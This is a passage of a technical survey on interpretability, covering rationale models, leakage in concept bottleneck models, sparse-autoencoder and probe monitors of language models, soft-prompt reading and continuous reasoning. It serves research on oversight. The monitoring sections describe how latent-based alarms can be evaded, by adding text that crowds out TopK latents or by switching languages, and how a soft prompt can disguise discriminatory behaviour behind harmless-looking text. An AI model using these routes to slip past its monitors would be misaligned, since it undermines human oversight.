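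Router weights may also be a poor basis for deciding which experts to delete. When pruning models meant for general use, Liu and colleagues got the best results by scoring each expert only on the average size of its output for the tokens it receives, ignoring the router's weights and selection frequencies. These scores beat the strongest earlier criterion by an average of 4.0 points across 16 benchmarks. Weights and frequencies depend heavily on the sample text, which helps only when the model will do one known kind of task.

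### When to trust a gate reading

Annealing, which means gradually lowering the softmax temperature, makes a gate look decisive. If the scores stay fixed, dividing the temperature by ten turns weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 into 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01 without adding any evidence for A. Annealing helps when the rest of the network keeps training as the gates harden, because the loss then reflects the error each commitment causes and the other parts can adapt. Gerlach's results suggest that this adaptation matters more than the exact schedule. In one of the logic-gate networks, fixing every gate two thirds of the way through training gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for rounding only at the end, and a gate-by-gate schedule did no better. But at very low temperatures a soft gate's gradients nearly vanish, so the gate may lock in an early mistake.

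With a hard forward pass and no noise, only the selected part produces the output. That is enough for someone who wants to know what the network computes. But it doesn't show that the selected part was the best candidate, and the scores of the unselected parts are not a ranking. Those parts have received only approximate gradients or, for a language model's unselected experts, none.

Any claim that one part matters more than another needs a removal test that fits the claim. Researchers should first compare the candidates' outputs on the same inputs and treat those that nearly match as a group. In the opening example, that means adding the weights of B and C and removing both together. If only one part will be kept, they should test each candidate alone, after retraining the rest of the network if the final version will also be retrained. For experts in a language model, they should measure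 the change in the model's prediction as well as in the layer's output, and report the most affected tokens alongside the average, because an expert that makes no difference to 95% of tokens may still be essential for the rest.

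## Explaining a prediction by selected words or named concepts

Researchers also build models that come with their own explanations. In one design, a *selector* network marks a few words of a text, called the *rationale*, and a *predictor* network uses them to answer. In another, the *concept bottleneck model*, one network reports a value for each named concept, such as "has wings", and a second network derives the answer from those values. These explanations are complete only if the second network receives nothing beyond what the reader sees. With soft values, the second network receives more, because a reader takes 0.05 to mean "no" while the network receives the exact number.

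### Words that are almost masked

Suppose that "terrible" has a value of −4 in one coordinate and that a soft mask of 0.05 scales it down to −0.2 before it reaches the predictor. The predictor multiplies this value by 20 and applies tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, giving −0.999. A mask of 1 would have given −1.000, and a mask of 0 would have given 0. The selector and predictor train together, so the predictor can learn the factor of 20, and a penalty on the sum of the masks favors small masks that rely on it. A display of only the words with masks above 0.5 would omit "terrible", even though it decided the answer.

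Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used masks $z_t$ of exactly 0 or 1. The selector gives each word a probability, draws a selection at random, and passes on only the selected words. Training minimises the expected value of

$$\|\hat y(z) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| ,$$

where $\hat y(z)$ is the prediction from the selected words. The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favors phrases over scattered words. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. The gradient comes from REINFORCE, the noisy sampling method described earlier for circuit masks.

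Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted a less noisy gradient. Their *HardKuma* masks are stretched and clipped like hard-concrete masks, but the original draw comes from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that the selector computes for each word. The probability of an exact zero is

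$$P(m = 0) = 1 - \bigl(1 - (1/12)^a\bigr)^b .$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between.

Mask values can still be fractional after training. At test time, the model checks whether each word's mask is most likely to be 0, 1 or a fraction. If a fraction is most likely, as it is for $a = b = 0.5$, the mask is set to the mean of the unstretched distribution, here 0.53. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero mask as selected, which is the right rule, since it would have included "terrible" in the example.

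Both studies used beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. The table shows how many of the selected words came from sentences that people had labelled as about the right aspect. The methods all selected 13–14% of the words for look and 7% each for smell and palate.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
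| Sampled binary masks | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma masks | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

HardKuma also predicted better than sampled masks from the same amount of text. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, it reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for sampled masks and 47.4% for a model given every word. The advantage may come from better gradients or from the extra information a fractional mask gives the predictor compared with a binary one. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but running the trained HardKuma model with rounded masks would have helped.

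Both lines of work have continued. Selectors often make their masks binary with Gumbel-softmax, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) notes. *LycheeDecode* (2026) uses HardKuma in a method for speeding up language models on long texts.

### Masks for a model that already exists

A rationale model has to learn its task and its explanations together. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced DiffMask to explain models that are already trained. DiffMask leaves the model frozen and trains small networks to predict from its hidden states which words can be removed. A learned constant vector replaces each removed word. Training minimises the expected number of words with non-zero masks, while requiring the model's output to stay close to the original. The masks are hard-concrete,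 and a word's score is the probability that its mask is not zero, because any non-zero value lets information through.

A frozen predictor can't learn a new factor of 20, though it may already contain one. DiffMask also addresses a more interesting problem, unrelated to soft values. In a toy task, a model is given the digits 8 8 3 1 3 9 and must output whether there are more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, since that also gives "yes". Yet the model gets over 99% of cases right, so it must be counting both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*, because a digit may turn out to be dispensable even though the model had to read it to establish that.

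DiffMask avoids the mistake here because each small network can drop a digit only if the hidden states show that it is irrelevant. Its scores for the hidden states matched the known correct answer almost perfectly, while those from exact search were far off. This accuracy comes from the restriction, not the relaxation. When De Cao and colleagues fitted masks to each input separately in a question-answering model, without the small networks, the explanations again became too short to be believable. As a plain search method, the relaxation also found the smallest sufficient subset only 33% of the time on sentences of up to 25 words, compared with 9% for REINFORCE.

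De Cao and colleagues also object to grading explanations against human labels, as in the beer reviews. Agreement with these labels measures whether an explanation is plausible to people, but the model may have relied on something else.

### Concepts that carry the class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes three ways to train the pair of networks. In *independent* training, the predictor learns from the true concept values. In *sequential* training, the concept network is trained first, and the predictor then learns from its outputs. In *joint* training, the two networks are trained together to minimize a weighted sum of the concept loss and the task loss.

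Suppose half of the animals in each of two classes have wings, but the photographs don't show which. The correct probability for "has wings" is then 0.5 for every photograph. A jointly trained network could instead output 0.51 for the first class and 0.52 for the second, which raises the concept loss by only about 0.0005 on average. A predictor that computes $\text{sigmoid}(1000(p - 0.515))$ from the output $p$ then identifies the class with over 99% confidence, and the task loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007. The concept doesn't explain this prediction, because the predictor uses a 0.01 difference that encodes the class and is unrelated to wings. The total loss would fall even if the concept loss counted a thousand times as much as the task loss.

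*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that training a unit to predict a concept makes it contain information about that concept but doesn't keep other information out. Researchers call the presence of this other information *leakage*.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured the effect on knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts. They also trained models with only one concept, which should do much worse. The table shows the models' grading errors.

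| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than is possible from the concept's true value alone. Margeloiu and colleagues considered sequential training nearly free of this problem, but its error was 0.01 to 0.08 lower than that of independent training for each of the ten concepts. Some of this difference may be harmless, since a sequential predictor can learn to allow for the concept network's mistakes.

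*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training does leak information. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the concepts, with every 4 and 5 removed from the data. The true concept values were therefore always "no" and carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A predictor trained on the reported probabilities still reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also carries some information about where the image lies among the other digits.

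Design choices unrelated to the concepts can change how much information leaks. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, a predictor given the true values of three concepts was 74.5% accurate. Accuracy rose to 95.9% with sequentially trained soft concepts, but only to 89.5% when the concept network ended in a sigmoid.

Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues asked models to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and supplied concepts for only two of the numbers. The true values of those two concepts allow 75% accuracy, but jointly trained models exceeded 90% by encoding information about the third number in the first two concepts. The extra unit didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and it sometimes encoded information about the other two.

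### Measuring leakage

Recent measures compare the learned concepts with the true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest because leakage is easiest to see there. It then compares how well the learned and true concepts predict the label as more concepts join the set, and averages the cases where the learned concepts do better.

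*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures two kinds of leakage. *Concept-task leakage* is the extra information that a reported concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. *Interconcept leakage* is the extra information that two reported concepts carry about each other. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, and 0.098 and 0.108 for CEM and ProbCBM, two designs that represent each concept by a vector. ProbCBM also had the highest interconcept leakage.

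A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A model can therefore have a leakage score near zero even though its concepts play no part in its answer. These figures also come from a single training run. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its information-based measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it, so small differences between models should be interpreted cautiously.

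### What hard concepts cost

Rounding concept values removes information hidden in their decimals, because 0.51 and 0.52 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless for the task. Soft concepts gave high accuracy, but rounded (hard) concepts reduced it to about 50%, as expected for useless concepts.

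Accuracy also falls on real tasks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give two reasons in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. First, the concepts may not contain enough information, and a soft model makes up for this by leaking. Second, the usual concept network predicts each concept separately. If an image leaves open whether an animal has fur or scales, the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the time independent draws give a hard predictor an impossible animal with both. A soft predictor can instead learn what a pair of 0.5s means.

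Havasi and colleagues address the second problem by predicting the concepts in sequence, so that a draw of "fur" can rule out "scales". For the first, they add a *side channel* of unnamed binary concepts that the model learns. Users can switch the channel off when they need a full explanation, and comparing the model with the channel on and off shows how much the named concepts leave out. They report that these changes made hard models competitive with leaky ones in accuracy, and that the hard models predicted the concepts much more accurately.

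*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In identifying 200 bird species with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. Its training included an extra loss term that penalized wrong answers when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. As a result, the model improved when users corrected its concepts, while similar models without this term often did not.

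Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each predictor used for a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the leaky and non-leaky models, about as many as in two runs of the non-leaky model. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly. It is weaker evidence about the explanation as a whole, because hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed units can add up, and they must determine many predictions to raise accuracy by 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a non-leaky model would offer no more. That is fair if the user knows the explanation is partial. A user who needs to know that nothing else influenced an answer, for example when checking for discrimination, can't rely on a leaky model.

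### Codes made of yes-or-no choices

Even with hard selection, the selector can pass the answer to the predictor, because it reads the whole text before choosing words. For example, it could select the first "the" in every positive review and the first "a" in every negative one. The predictor would then be as accurate as the selector, even though the masks are binary and the rationale is one word long. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that popular methods which train the selector and predictor together can encode predictions in the selection this way.

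Requiring coherent phrases doesn't prevent the choice of words from encoding the rating. The beer reviews average about 145 words, so a ten-word phrase can start in 136 places, and the choice can convey about 7 bits. A rating from 0 to 5 in half-stars needs only 3.5 bits. The models of Lei and colleagues mostly chose words from the right sentences, which rules out a code as crude as selecting "the" for one rating and "a" for another. But which words they chose within those sentences could still have conveyed extra information to the predictor.

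Binary concepts can also form a code. In the wings example, a jointly trained model could report "yes" for one class and "no" for the other. It would be wrong about wings half the time, which is no worse than always reporting "yes". Eight concepts that the images don't determine would be enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. Independent training prevents this, because the predictor sees only true concept values and so never learns the code.

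High accuracy from binary concepts does not prove that those concepts are the reasons for a prediction, even when the predictor receives only their hard values. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images with random planes, and gave a predictor the true side of each plane for every image. The predictor classified digits as odd or even with 56% accuracy from one such concept and 78% from 100 of them (92% in soft form). Each concept was meaningless, but enough of them together narrow down what an image shows.

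### Testing the explanation

Rounding is the quickest way to test whether a predictor uses information hidden in decimal values. For a rationale, the test sets every word the reader sees to 1 and every other word to 0, then runs the predictor again. For concepts, it rounds each value at 0.5. A fall in accuracy may only mean that the predictor was never trained on such inputs, so it should be retrained on the rounded values before anyone draws a conclusion. Any remaining loss comes from removing the decimals. Some of the lost information may be legitimate, since 0.95 and 0.55 represent different degrees of confidence that an animal has fur.

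A clearer test is to compare the model with a predictor trained on the true concept values. If the model's reported concepts predict the label better than the true ones do, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The test works best with one concept or a few weak ones at a time. With all ten concepts, the joint X-ray model had a larger error than the predictor given the true values (0.42 against 0.16), so it would have passed, although the one-concept versions leaked badly.

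Users can also *intervene*, replacing reported concepts with their true values to see how the answer changes. If the predictor uses the concepts as intended, accuracy should rise with each correction. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of soft joint models dipped partway through a series of corrections, presumably because each correction erased leaked information that the predictor relied on. Hard models started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly, but eventually reached high accuracy.

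Passing this test does not show that a model's own values represent the concepts well. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary image classifier with no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values during training. The classifier responded well to corrections, but its own values for those units were much less predictive of the concepts than those of the bottleneck models (a score of 0.81 against about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance). An intervention only shows how the predictor treats a true value that someone supplies, so establishing what the model's own values mean requires a separate check.

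Researchers can test for a binary code by checking whether a concept's reported value depends on the class among images with the same true value for that concept. This dependence may also arise without a code, for example if wings are harder to see in one species than in another. Replacing the joint predictor with one trained only on true concept values helps distinguish these cases, because accuracy will drop sharply if it depended on a code.

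Selected words can be tested by checking how accurately a new predictor infers the answer from them, but the result depends on the predictor's training data. A predictor trained on the selector's own choices will learn that "the" means positive, just as the first predictor did. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor that estimates the answer from *any* subset of the input. One way to get such a predictor is to train it on randomly chosen subsets and only then show it the selected words. Given "the" alone, it can only guess. Because it must handle so many different subsets, it may be somewhat inaccurate on all of them, so its accuracy on the selected words should be compared with its accuracy on random selections of the same length.

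## Monitoring a model through features or continuous reasoning

Most language models aren't designed to produce explanations, as rationale models and concept bottlenecks are, so overseers have to watch their activations or read the reasoning they write before answering. Both methods can involve a continuous value that the overseer treats as a yes or no, or as a word.

### Setting an alarm on a latent

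A simple monitor runs an SAE on a model's activations and raises an alarm when a chosen latent's strength passes a threshold. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), for example, uses SAEs to monitor topics.

Suppose the SAE's L1 penalty lowers every strength by 0.2, as in the earlier example with $c = 0.4$. If an overseer sets the alarm threshold to 0.5 to catch true strengths of 0.5 and above, the monitor will miss those between 0.5 and 0.7, because the SAE outputs them as 0.3 to 0.5.

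Calibration fixes this case. The overseer runs the SAE on labelled examples, sees that the relevant ones have reported strengths of 0.3 or more, and sets the threshold there. But calibration can't help with a feature that the penalty has set to zero, because no threshold separates it from one that is absent.

A calibrated threshold is also valid only for the SAE it was calibrated on. If a new SAE has a 50% larger penalty, shrinkage shifts its activations by 0.3, so the old threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a true strength of 0.6. In a TopK SAE with no shrinkage, the same threshold corresponds to a true strength of 0.3 and will cause more false alarms.

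Even within one SAE, the shift depends on which other features are present. In the earlier example of three equally strong features with overlapping directions, the SAE gave a value of 0.71 for a feature that would get 0.8 if it occurred alone. An alarm with a threshold of 0.75 would detect the feature when it occurs alone but miss it when it occurs with the other two. Calibration examples should therefore resemble the inputs that the monitor will receive in use.

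Hard selection removes the shrinkage, but TopK keeps a latent only if its score is among the k highest on that input. In the earlier example, it drops a score of 1.8 on one input and keeps a score of 0.9 on another where other latents score lower. Someone might therefore avoid the alarm by adding text that strongly activates other latents. JumpReLU doesn't have this problem, and neither does BatchTopK once it uses its fixed threshold. The overseer can also read a latent's score before the selection step, since monitoring doesn't require sparsity.

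### Latents that match a feature but don't detect it

Before setting a threshold, the overseer must pick a latent. One common method is to find a direction for the concept and take the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to it. Bal tested whether latents chosen this way respond to their features, using the toy model described earlier, which represents 22 features well in 8 dimensions.

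Bal matched each feature to one of the SAE's 128 latents by absolute cosine similarity, then ran three tests. The first test measured how often the latent was active on 500 inputs that contained only that feature. For the second, Bal set the latent to zero on such inputs and divided the drop in the model's output for the feature by the average change in its other outputs. Bal calls this ratio *specificity*. For the third, called *steering*, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured the rise in the feature's output in the same way.

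In a good TopK SAE ($k = 4$), all 22 features matched a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, and the median ablation specificity was 134. But two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present. The table shows those two features, 8 and 5, with the features that share their latents.

| Feature | Matched latent | Latent's direction | Active when feature is present | Specificity of ablation |
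| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78 | Same | 100% | 535 |
| 8 | 78 | Opposite (similarity 0.9997) | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 22 | Same | 100% | 347 |
| 5 | 22 | Opposite (similarity 0.9998) | 0% | 0 |

The toy model has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Two features that rarely occur together can share one direction with opposite signs, so that at strength 0.8, feature 1 moves the activation by +0.8 and feature 8 moves it by −0.8. The SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero, so latent 78 is 0.8 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 8. Training a better SAE won't change this, because the more closely the latent matches feature 1's direction, the more exactly it points opposite to feature 8's.

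The same latents were excellent for steering. When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310. Forcing latent 22 to a negative value did the same for feature 5, with a specificity of 203. Steering bypasses the encoder, so it can use negative values that the encoder would never produce. A latent that passes a steering test can therefore be useless for monitoring, and a monitor needs its own test on inputs that contain the feature.

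Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent per shared direction. But the matching ignored sign and kept only the closest latent, so it could have missed a second latent that points towards feature 8 with slightly lower similarity and responds to it normally. The SAE had room for one, with 128 latents for 22 features. If such a latent exists, a search that respected sign would find it, and a monitor could use it to detect feature 8. Feature 8 should also be visible in the matched latent's score before the encoder discards negative values.

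The results for a degraded SAE ($k = 13$) are harder to interpret. In Bal's first runs, 17 of 22 matched latents never responded, but only about 11% of features had a match above 0.90 at this setting, so most of the 17 were poor matches. When Bal retrained the SAE with stricter control of randomness, 18 of 22 features had a good match, and 3 of those 18 latents never responded. Because the results changed so much at the same $k$, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often matched latents fail to respond.

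Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating a direction for each of 83 concepts by taking the average activations on 8 prompts with the concept and subtracting the average on 8 prompts without it. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose similarity to the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents was never active when its concept was present. With so few latents, that result is compatible with a true rate of such failures anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The other 76 concepts had no match at that threshold, which may matter more, although directions estimated from 16 prompts are noisy. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

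Running the encoder on inputs that contain the feature takes almost no compute and would have caught all of these silent latents. Bal advises repeating the check whenever the SAE is retrained, and using a latent only to select cases for closer review, never to trigger or withhold an automatic action.

### Latents against simple probes

An overseer with labelled examples can skip the SAE and train a supervised probe on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. It mainly used JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

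They built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

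With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful average gain at any setting. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the labels were wrong.

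A monitor will meet inputs unlike its training data, and SAE probes often did worse on such inputs. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations (chance is 0.5). Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the phrase itself in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but someone could evade a monitor that relied on that label by switching languages.

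SAE probes can look better than they are when the baseline is weak. All the tests so far used only the last token, whereas a monitor usually has to watch a whole text. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still saw only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that learn softmax weights over all the tokens, the SAE's share fell to 8.7%. (Soft weights are harmless here because nobody reads them as an explanation.)

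The SAEs' one notable success was exposing likely labelling errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single latent's predictions seemed to conflict with many labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression also turned up mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE.

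Over eight generations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) design, probing improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same weakness on artificial data with known features, so the poor results aren't just due to badly chosen tasks.

AUC can also make a monitor look more useful than it is. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the monitor's AUC is about 0.995. Yet it raises roughly 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. Evaluators should therefore compare monitors at the same low false-alarm rate.

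*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with the model's own behaviour and reaches the conclusion in its title. Its monitors include linear probes, so replacing latents with probes doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. Probes can still supplement other safeguards. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and follow-up work combines linear probes with separate classifiers that read the text.

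### Reading a soft prompt as text

Overseers who read text instead of activations need the text to be what the model used. In *prompt tuning*, engineers leave the model unchanged and place a few vectors before the embeddings of the input's tokens, using gradient descent to find vectors that make the model perform a task. This relaxes the choice of words, because the vectors don't have to be the embeddings of any tokens. To interpret these vectors, called a *soft prompt*, people often replace each one with the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with it.

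Many vectors decode to the same token. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" with embedding $(1, 0)$ and "no" with embedding $(0, 1)$. The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.5)$ and $(9, -3)$ all decode to "yes", but the model receives three different inputs and may respond differently to each. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most 15.6 bits. The vector that replaces it in GPT-2 large has 1,280 coordinates, or 20,480 bits at 16-bit precision, although the model can't use all of those bits.

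Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading the nearest text can be. They trained soft prompts to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma\, \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \| v_l - e_l \|^2 ,$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_L$ are the embeddings of a text they had chosen in advance. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks or random sentences, and training started from the text's own embeddings. The table shows the average results for GPT-2 large with $\gamma = 0.01$. The overlap is an F1 score for how many words the nearest text shares with the chosen one.

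| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt near unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though the text nearest to the prompt was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, which made the model grade film reviews, was nearest to a line of computer code. Keeping prompts close to a correct description of the task reduced accuracy about as much as keeping them close to irrelevant text.

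The effect was stronger in larger models. On two-class film reviews, the accuracy loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues searched for misleading prompts on purpose, so their experiment shows that reading a soft prompt from its nearest text can be completely wrong, but it doesn't measure how often that happens when nobody intends to mislead. They warn that a company could deliberately sell a misleading soft prompt for ranking job applicants. Its nearest text could be a harmless description while its vectors make the model discriminate against a minority.

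An overseer can use the discretisation gap to test whether the nearest text adequately describes the vectors. The overseer replaces the vectors with the embeddings of that text and runs the model again. If the description is adequate, the model should perform the task about as well and make similar decisions. If accuracy collapses, the text has left out whatever made the prompt work.

### Feeding vectors back in place of words

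Many models reason in writing before they answer, which researchers call *chain of thought*. At each step the model calculates probabilities for the next token and chooses a token, whose embedding becomes the next input. *Continuous reasoning* skips this choice and feeds back a vector that need not match any token's embedding.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, feed back the average embedding, weighted by the probabilities:

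$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k .$$

If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" has 0.4, the next input is 60% of the embedding for "add" plus 40% of the embedding for "multiply". The method needs no training. To show that the reasoning remains readable, Zhang and colleagues print the most probable token at each step, so a reader sees "add" but not "multiply".

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input. The model would normally use this vector to calculate next-token probabilities. When fed back, the vector is called a *continuous thought*, and it need not be a mixture of token embeddings. Hao and colleagues first fine-tune a model on written reasoning, then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts, one stage at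 a time. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so training does not require a thought to contain the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous thought can keep several options open. Their ProsQA task gives a network of made-up facts ("every dax is a wug") and asks which of two conclusions follows, so a model has to find the right path through the facts. In one example, they made the model switch back to words after a single thought. The most probable option was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches together. An overseer who read the first thought as "lempus" would have missed the branch the model eventually took.

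Their accuracy figures, however, give reason to doubt that the thoughts did the searching.

| GPT-2 trained with | School mathematics | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, identical "pause" tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the improvement comes from the staged training, and a model without continuous thoughts does almost as well. On school mathematics, continuous thoughts score 10 points higher than pause tokens, so their content probably matters there.

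### One line of reasoning or several

The evidence suggests that pretrained models not trained on token mixtures follow a single line of reasoning when given one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined nearly a million steps of Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. At each step they ran the model on the mixture, on its top token alone and on its second token alone. The predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the top token and usually very different from those from the second. They also built mixtures of two tokens with different meanings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Traces of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, after which the token weighted 0.6 dominated.

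This undermines the mathematical argument for Soft Thinking, which assumes that running the model on an average input gives the average of its outputs. Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, and would answer correctly 90% of the time after "add" and 10% of the time after "multiply". Its average accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, but a model that follows only the top token will be right 90% of the time. In a different problem, following only the top token could make it wrong 90% of the time, with no chance of recovering through the other option.

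The two teams also disagree about performance. Zhang and colleagues reported that Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average on mathematics from 83.8% to 86.3%, while Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the average on eight benchmarks from 82.4% to 80.1%. Zhang and colleagues used a rule that ends the reasoning once the model is confident, and they reported results from the best of several settings for it. Without that rule, Soft Thinking's accuracy on a mathematics competition was 73.3%, below the 76.9% for ordinary reasoning, so the mixtures alone don't explain the gain.

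Wu and colleagues improved the results by adding Gumbel noise to the probabilities, which sometimes makes a less likely token the top one. An overseer of such a system should read the noisy mixture, because the model's original probabilities may have a different top token.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports the same collapse in QwQ-32B. Replacing a mixture with its top token barely changed the hidden states (an average cosine similarity of 0.996). But most of the mixtures were already close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a 96:4 split, and when the probability was more evenly split, it was often between punctuation marks. A fairer test gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. In the last layers, the trained model's predictions still became concentrated, while those of an untrained copy stayed spread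 out. The effect grew during training, which suggests that learning to predict single tokens causes it.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then removed the continuous thoughts from fine-tuned Coconut models. Across four models, accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most 1 point. The final answer was already dominant at the first thought, so the models seem to have solved the problem while reading the question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that patterns researchers had attributed to continuous reasoning also appear in models that feed nothing back, and even in untrained ones. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and a similar method, CODI, gained nothing from seeing several valid solutions to the same problem.

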